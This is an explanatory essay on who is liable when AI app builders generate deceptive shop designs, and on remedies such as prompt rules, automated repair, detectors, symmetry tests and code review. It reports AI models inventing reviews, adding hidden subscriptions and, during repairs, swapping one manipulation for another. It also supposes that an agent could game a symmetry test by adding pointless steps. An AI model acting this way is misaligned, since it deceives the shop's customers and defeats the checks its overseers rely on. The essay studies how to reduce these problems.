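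American judges have also attributed an AI agent's actions to the person directing it. In 2026, a federal appeals court considered a shopping agent by the AI company Perplexity that made purchases on Amazon. On the evidence before it, the court held that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's systems (William Fry, *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents*, 2026). But the case was about computer-access law, and users ask a shopping agent to make purchases, whereas the candle seller never asked for a fake review.

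The best objection to holding the owner responsible is that it would be unfair. An owner who cannot program may have bought the tool because they needed an expert, and the provider knows far more about the tool's faults. This is a good reason to let the owner recover money from the provider, but not to deny customers a refund. Most participants in the shoe shop experiment also held the person who wrote the prompts responsible.

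### The developer

If the candle seller had hired a freelancer who prompted the AI and accepted its code, customers would still normally bring their claims against the seller. Whether the seller could then recover its losses from the freelancer would depend on their contract and on whether a competent developer would have caught the problem. A freelancer who delivered a checkout with a hidden paid subscription would have trouble showing reasonable care, but one who delivered a bright button that the seller had seen and liked would be harder to blame.

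The EU directive may also apply directly to the freelancer, because its definition of a trader includes anyone acting on a trader's behalf. Whether that covers someone who builds a page and has no further role is debatable. A regulator would rarely have good reason to pursue an employee.

Krauß and colleagues warn that developers who reuse ChatGPT's designs without scrutiny could face legal consequences. They also note how little research there is on the legal position of people who publish deceptive generated content, knowingly or not, so the warning is not based on cases. Lin argues that designers should become mainly responsible for auditing what the AI creates, rather than for creating pages themselves. This is a proposal for professional ethics, but it could gain legal force if courts came to treat such audits as part of ordinary care. The proposal would do little for the candle seller,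 who is also the shop's only designer.

### The provider

AI companies' terms generally make users responsible for checking the output. OpenAI's December 2024 Terms of Use for people outside Europe require users to "evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness for your use case" before using or sharing it. Users must also ensure that the output is lawful, and OpenAI's liability is limited to what the user paid over 12 months or $100, whichever is more. If the candle seller had used ChatGPT under these terms, they could recover very little from OpenAI. But the terms cannot take away the rights of customers who never agreed to them.

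Those customers would still need a law that makes the provider responsible, and consumer law is a poor fit because the provider did not sell them anything. The proposed Digital Fairness Act regulates practices between traders and consumers, and it would not cover businesses that sell only to other businesses. A candle seller setting up a business is not a consumer, so the act does not seem to cover an app builder's dealings with the seller, even though Article 10 refers to "designing" an interface as well as operating one. The Legal 500 still expects online software suppliers to face pressure from clients that have to comply.

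In 2024, the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing tool, of giving its users the means to deceive people, because a few words of input could produce a detailed review with invented facts. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature. Under new leadership, the FTC cancelled the resulting order in December 2025. It concluded that the complaint did not show a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The case would have been a useful precedent for holding AI providers responsible, and its reversal suggests that the FTC is unlikely to try again soon.

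There is still a reasonable argument for holding providers liable. A provider chose how to train and test its model and can correct it for all future shops at once, and the candle seller did not request the deception. But the provider does not know whether a shop has satisfied customers or a sale that ends at midnight. Holding the provider liable would be easiest to justify for an unrequested paid subscription that is ticked by default, which is wrong whatever the shop's circumstances, and hardest for a countdown that the owner could have connected to a real sale.

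App builders that also host the finished site are more exposed to liability than companies that only supply a model. Under the Digital Services Act, a hosting company is generally not liable for users' illegal material until it knows about it, and must then act quickly to remove it. If a customer reported the candle shop, the app builder could not ignore the report. But the protection applies to information that a user provides, and it is debatable whether a review that the app builder's own AI made up counts as the candle seller's information. American law raises a similar question, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from liability for information that comes from someone else.

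## What reduces the risk?

No method tested so far reliably keeps deceptive designs out of generated pages. Extra rules in the prompt seemed to help one model but not another. On small examples, asking a model to repair a finished page worked better, although some repairs added false information. A careful person could catch much of what is left, but nobody appears to have tested which review procedures help people spot deceptive designs. The safeguards that app builders advertise are mostly about security.

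### Putting rules in the prompt

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Chen and colleagues found more deceptive designs when their prompts favoured the business, so they ran a second study to test whether other instructions would reduce the number. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the models with the most and the fewest affected components in their main audit. Each model wrote six types of component (deal banners, membership sign-ups, featured products, user ratings, order tracking and search panels) six times under each of three new instructions, which gave 216 components in all.

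The first instruction was a single sentence telling the model to avoid deceptive or manipulative designs. The second defined them in six rules, such as not hiding important information and not making an interaction harder than it needs to be. The third listed 12 rules based on human values and never mentioned deception. The rules included protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping people "feel calm and in control".

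For comparison, the researchers reused components from the main audit that the same two models had written with no added instruction or with usability rules.

| Added instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro (of 36) | DeepSeek-V3 (of 36) | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 17 | 54.2% |
| Usability rules | 19 | 22 | 56.9% |
| Avoid deception | 17 | 18 | 48.6% |
| Definition of deception | 16 | 17 | 45.8% |
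| Human-value rules | 11 | 17 | 38.9% |

All three new instructions did better than no instruction, but the differences between the five conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.21). Differences this large would turn up about one time in five even if the instructions had no effect. The drop from 54.2% to 38.9% is 15.3 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 31 points, so the value rules could be very useful or nearly useless.

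That drop came entirely from Gemini, whose count fell from 22 to 11 while DeepSeek's stayed at 17. Taken alone, Gemini's drop has a p-value of about 0.01. But the table allows eight comparisons with the "none" row (four instructions on two models), and the largest of eight differences will often look impressive by chance. A standard correction for this raises the p-value to about 0.07. The value rules probably helped Gemini 2.5 Pro with these six components. The results don't support the claim that such rules help models in general, and DeepSeek's unchanged count is evidence against it.

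The instructions also changed some kinds of deceptive design more than others. Under the value rules, cases of interface interference fell from 43 to 26 and forced action from 15 to 6. Social engineering, which includes urgency messages and guilt about cancelling, stayed between 10 and 12 in all five conditions, even when the rules prohibited exploiting people's biases.

Some of the improvement may be cosmetic. According to the models' explanations, the rule about calm led to neutral colours, and the rule about informed consent led to a "View Details" button in place of "Buy Now". Few customers would have felt deceived by the original button. The annotators also used those explanations when labelling the components. A model given 12 rules about human values may describe the same button in more innocent terms, and the study cannot show how much of the drop came from such descriptions.

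The biggest gap is that nobody has tested the value rules together with a sales goal. The rules replaced the sales goal in the prompt, but a shop owner who pastes in the 12 rules will probably still ask for more sales.

### Asking a model to repair the page

A builder can also ask a model for a less manipulative version after the page is built. In *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o on 26 pages and page elements they had made. Four were fair, and the other 22 contained deceptive designs such as countdown timers, hidden subscriptions and confusing questions.

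Researchers gave the model the HTML of each design with the request "Make that less manipulative", then fed the answer back with the same request until they had ten versions. They did this five times for each design. After studying the mistakes, they repeated everything with a longer opening prompt that added 12 rules, which brought the total to 2,600 redesigns. With both prompts, the third version was the best on average, and later rounds mostly added new problems.

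| Result for deceptive designs after three rounds | Short prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation completely removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Little change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Page broken, or essential information false or missing | 16% | 3% |

Some repairs replaced one deceptive design with another. With the short prompt, GPT-4o often rewrote a message that shamed people for refusing, but then made one button grey so it looked disabled. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL, and reversed the meaning of a confusing checkbox, so people would do the opposite of what they intended. With both prompts, it sometimes added a claim that customers could cancel a subscription at any time. That may be worse than a countdown, because somebody could subscribe relying on a right that doesn't exist.

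The longer prompt probably works less well than its results suggest. Schäfer and colleagues wrote its rules after seeing what went wrong on these 26 designs, then tested the prompt on the same designs. Two researchers had to agree on every rating for the short prompt, but only one rated the redesigns from the longer prompt. A fair test would use pages the researchers had not seen when they wrote the rules.

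They also tested only seven types of deceptive design, all of them interface interference or social engineering. They left out forced registration and obstruction because they had in mind a tool that runs in the visitor's browser, somewhat like an ad blocker. Such a tool can rewrite a button but can't create a cancellation process that the shop never built. Someone building the shop can create one, and also knows whether customers really can cancel at any time. That advantage is lost if they publish the repaired page without reviewing it.

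### Detectors and what they miss

Other tools flag what looks deceptive without changing the page. Researchers usually describe these tools' errors using precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that the tool finds.

*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (2026) reports precision and recall for an AI agent that examined portals where people make requests about their personal data. On a sample of 100, the agent was good at noticing unnecessary steps, with 95.2% precision and 90.9% recall. For hidden information, precision was 80.5% but recall was only 40.5%, so the agent missed about six cases in ten. Human reviewers have the same weakness with missing prices and terms.

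*DECEPTICON*, the study of deceptive designs that manipulate web agents, tested how well AI models detect those designs. Every model correctly identified a deceptive design at least once in 63% or more of the tasks that contained one. When the models had to be right at every step of a task, accuracy ranged from 32% to 71% across models. The first figure is more relevant to a shop owner, because one correct warning is enough reason to start looking for the problem.

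*Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) reports the best overall figures for a detector, with 91% precision and 88% recall. These figures come from held-back parts of the study's own data, so the detector may do worse on unfamiliar sites. It sometimes flagged pushy but legitimate pop-ups and missed designs that appeared only after several clicks, which is where a difficult cancellation process would be.

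*Learning to Detect UI Principle Violations via Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar limit in automated accessibility checkers such as Lighthouse. These tools are precise about the rules they cover but can't judge context, such as whether an error message explains the error. With deceptive design, the missing context is often a fact about the business. A page that says "Only two left" looks the same whether the shop has two left or 2,000, so a checker can't tell from the page whether the message is useful or a lie.

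### A symmetry test, worked through

Some deceptive designs are easy to measure without knowing anything about the business. Lin proposes "Ethical Unit Tests", automatic tests that would run inside tools such as Cursor and v0 to check that refusing is as easy as accepting. They are only a proposal so far, but a basic version is easy to sketch.

Suppose the candle shop sells a monthly membership. A test program joins and then cancels, counting the steps, and measures the two buttons on the sign-up form:

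```js
expect(cancelSteps).toBeLessThanOrEqual(joinSteps);
expect(area(declineButton)).toBeGreaterThanOrEqual(0.8 * area(acceptButton));
expect(contrast(declineButton)).toBeGreaterThanOrEqual(4.5);
```

The 80% in the second line is an arbitrary choice. The 4.5 in the third line is the minimum contrast that the main accessibility guidelines recommend for ordinary text. Contrast is (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05), where L1 is the brightness of the lighter colour and L2 is the brightness of the darker one, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A pale grey link with a brightness of 0.5 on a white page has a contrast of 1.05 / 0.55, or about 1.9.

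| Measurement | Joining or accepting | Cancelling or declining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 2 | 6 | Fails |
| Size in pixels | 240 × 48 | 90 × 20 (16% of the area) | Fails |
| Contrast | 7.4 | 1.9 | Fails |

This page fails all three checks, and the failures show the owner what to fix. The test can run again after every change, so it would fail if an agent later shrank the "No thanks" link.

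A bad page can also pass the test easily. It could have two equal buttons marked "Yes, save me money" and "No, I like paying more", a pre-ticked box, a free month with no mention of later charges, or a countdown that restarts, because the test doesn't check for any of these. The test also counts a phone call to customer service as one step, the same as a click. An agent told only to make the test pass could add four pointless steps to the sign-up process.

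If the form has no decline button, a badly written test may skip the comparison and report success. The test can also fail a page that is fair to customers, for example if the shop asks people to confirm before it deletes their order history.

Symmetry tests are useful for checking sign-ups, cookie banners and cancellations, but not for catching false claims. An invented review would pass because there is no second option to compare it with.

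### Procedures for human reviewers

Organised review has a long record of finding ordinary defects. Kamalı and colleagues describe the formal inspections that Michael Fagan introduced in 1976. A small team with assigned roles met to check the code against a written checklist, and the code could not move to the next stage until someone had verified the corrections. Fagan reported that inspections caught up to 80% of errors before testing in some cases. But inspections combined preparation, meetings, checklists and follow-up, so that figure doesn't measure the effect of a checklist alone.

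Later research cast doubt on whether inspection meetings help. One study found that reviewers caught most defects while preparing alone, and another found no significant difference in detection with or without a meeting. This matters for small businesses, which can arrange a separate reader much more easily than a formal inspection. However, these studies dealt with programming errors, and a method that finds miscalculated totals may not find a missing cancel button.

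The four annotators in Chen and colleagues' main audit all had a background in interaction design, yet they disagreed a lot in the first two rounds of labelling. They then reviewed the definitions, wrote more precise rules for difficult cases and eventually reached an average agreement of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Written criteria evidently make people more consistent, which suggests that checklists for deceptive design could help. The annotators' only task was to look for deceptive designs, though, so a checklist won't necessarily make busy developers notice more of them.

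Chen and colleagues suggest that AI companies attach a short checklist to the riskiest components. A checklist for deal banners would cover countdowns, limited-time claims and missing or hidden prices. They also suggest that the model warn people when it writes such a component. Neither idea has test results yet. Skitka's flight simulator experiments give some reason to doubt that warnings work, because a general prompt to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference. A specific warning, such as "this form has no way to decline", might work better because the builder would know what to look at.

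The evidence for training is also mixed. A lesson about automation errors helped the students in the simulator follow fewer wrong instructions, but participants in the shoe shop experiment who knew more about deceptive design were no more likely to object to it. No study cited here trained developers to recognise deceptive designs and then measured what they caught.

For smaller changes and other workplace procedures, the best recent evidence is developers' opinions. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. Survey respondents marked the measures they had used or seen and picked the two most helpful.

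| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The system blocks changes above a certain size | 18% | 11% |
| The company offers training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

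These answers concern code review in general, and the researchers caution that people finding a strategy helpful does not show that it works. The response rate was 9%, so people with strong feelings about review may be overrepresented. Still, blocking large changes addresses a common complaint, since 47% of respondents said they had to review changes that were too large at least half the time.

Explaining the purpose of a change looks most promising against deceptive designs. One engineering manager asked his team to submit each change with a plan that explained the design and the reasons for it. A developer who has to write down why a newsletter box is ticked by default will either find a reason or untick it. Reviewing one's own change first is the only measure in the table that someone working alone can easily adopt.

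### When AI helps with the review

Many teams now use AI to review AI-written code. In the same survey, 82% of respondents had used AI for review. Of those who answered questions about its effects, 78% thought it had improved quality and 68% thought it had improved speed. Yet 46% worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. Developers reported strategies that helped with the other main problems with AI review, such as vague or long-winded comments, but none that helped with this one.

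The 46% figure measures worry, which might be misplaced, and conscientious reviewers may worry more than careless ones who skip the work. But the worry has some basis, because 54% said that AI comments missed at least one important issue at least half the time. Kamalı and colleagues cite an earlier study in which AI assistance led reviewers to find more minor issues but no additional serious ones. Newman and colleagues also warn that tools that direct people's attention can make them worse at finding problems on their own.

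AI review doesn't seem to have solved the workload problem either. People who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of code than people who didn't. The researchers think heavy workloads probably lead people to adopt AI review, so this difference doesn't show that AI review made the problem worse.

An AI reviewer could look for deceptive designs if asked to. More than half of respondents (55%) had used or seen reusable instructions that tell the AI what a team expects. A shop could add a few lines to such instructions about pre-ticked boxes, missing prices and reviews without a source. Without those lines, the AI reviewer may fail to flag a countdown, because it may have learned from the same web pages as the AI that wrote the code.

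Running several passes or agents on the same change was just as common (55%), but it may not solve this problem, because some interviewees found that the extra agents sometimes reported the same issues as the first.

### Defaults that nobody has to switch on

The remedies so far work only if the builder already worries about deceptive design. Someone who has never heard of it won't paste 12 value rules into a prompt, so Chen and colleagues recommend that AI companies include such rules in the hidden instructions their models receive with every request for a web page.

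If the 28% relative reduction in the second study were real, 28% fewer deceptive designs would escape review, even among people who review nothing. The reduction would be half for Gemini and zero for DeepSeek, so a company would have to test the rules on its own model before relying on them.

The changes companies have publicly described are less ambitious. OpenAI banned users from creating fake reviews, but ChatGPT still wrote them for the shoe shop. Lovable offers a free scan for security problems before publication. The writing tool Rytr agreed to drop its review generator only after the FTC accused it.

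No model developer or app builder appears to have announced a built-in instruction against deceptive designs or a scan for them before publication. Some may exist, since companies often keep their built-in instructions private. Lin's proposed checks inside Cursor and v0 would fill this gap, but neither company appears to have adopted them.

Security is an understandable place to start. A scanner can find a missing database rule without knowing what the app does, and hardly any customer wants an insecure database. But some customers want countdown timers, so an app builder that refused to make them could lose business to a competitor that would.

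A scanner can detect some deceptive designs without any knowledge of the business. It can find a pre-ticked paid extra, or load a page twice to see whether the countdown has restarted. An app builder could also supply a review section that stays empty until a real customer writes something. The owner could still type in a fake review, but only deliberately.

### Should anyone still read the code?

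Developers disagree about whether people should review AI-written code. Some want a person to check every change, others want people to check only the risky ones, and a few companies have decided that people should test what the code does instead of reading it. An invented review on a product page is a useful case for comparing these approaches, because the page works without errors but the review harms customers and is probably illegal.

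OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, and the Debian operating system project both require human review of every pull request, according to Newman and colleagues. They cite security and the need for a person to be responsible. Reviewing every change is especially important for catching deceptive designs, because one can be a single word in a routine change that a more selective reviewer would skip.

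People can't keep up with the reviewing. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to, and one interviewee said he had lost the patience to read line by line. If a rule requires somebody to approve everything, people can easily end up clicking "approve" without a proper review.

Someone who reads all the code would at least see an invented customer review, since its text is usually there, but they may not recognize it as fake. An employee of a large shop may assume that the marketing department supplied it. The owner of a shop that opens tomorrow would know it is fake because the shop has had no customers, but could have seen it on the page without reading any code.

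Reviewing according to risk aims developers' limited attention at the code where mistakes do the most damage. Many developers already do this informally, and 36% of those who answered said they judge how risky a change is before deciding how closely to read it. An hour of careful review on the cancellation process probably prevents more harm than ten minutes on each of six search panels.

Reviewing only the worst-affected types of component would miss many deceptive designs. In Chen and colleagues' main audit, the four worst of the 15 types (deal banners, membership sign-ups, membership cancellations and account creation) accounted for 259 of the 603 affected components, or 43%. A team that reviewed only those four types would read about a quarter of the components and miss more than half of the affected ones. The review would prevent more of the harm if the most harmful designs are concentrated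 in forms that take people's money, which is plausible but has not been measured.

Risk-based review would probably miss the invented customer quotation, because engineers tend to associate risk with payments, passwords and personal data rather than text on a page. Chen and colleagues' ranking wouldn't help either, because the components they audited contained no invented endorsements. The team can fix this simply by adding claims about customers, stock and sales to its list of things that always need a human check.

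The third position, a ban on human review, is less reckless than it sounds. StrongDM, which builds software with AI agents, has a rule for them that Newman and colleagues quote: "Code **must not** be reviewed by humans." People are poor at finding rare faults in long documents, and they get worse as the volume grows, whereas an automatic test checks the thousandth change as thoroughly as the first. Customers see prices, buttons and claims rather than code, so a test that behaves like a customer checks the right things. It can go through all six screens of a cancellation process, which a tired reviewer might not do.

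Online replies to this approach have criticised the quality of the code such projects publish, and some developers insist that a person must make the final decision to merge. A more serious problem for consumers is that tests check only what somebody thought to test. A typical purchase test would pass if it could add a candle to the cart and pay for it, even if the invented review was on the screen.

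Before launching a new online shop, the owner can empty its database of customers, orders and reviews, then open the site. Any review, sales figure or "12 people are looking at this" message that still appears isn't based on the shop's records. This may be the best check for a new shop. It takes a few minutes, and the owner can ask the app builder to clear the data, so it requires no programming knowledge or familiarity with deceptive design. The test would miss fake reviews if the assistant's code adds them back to the database as sample data when the shop starts up. It also can't pick out one fake among thousands of real reviews in a shop that has been open for years.
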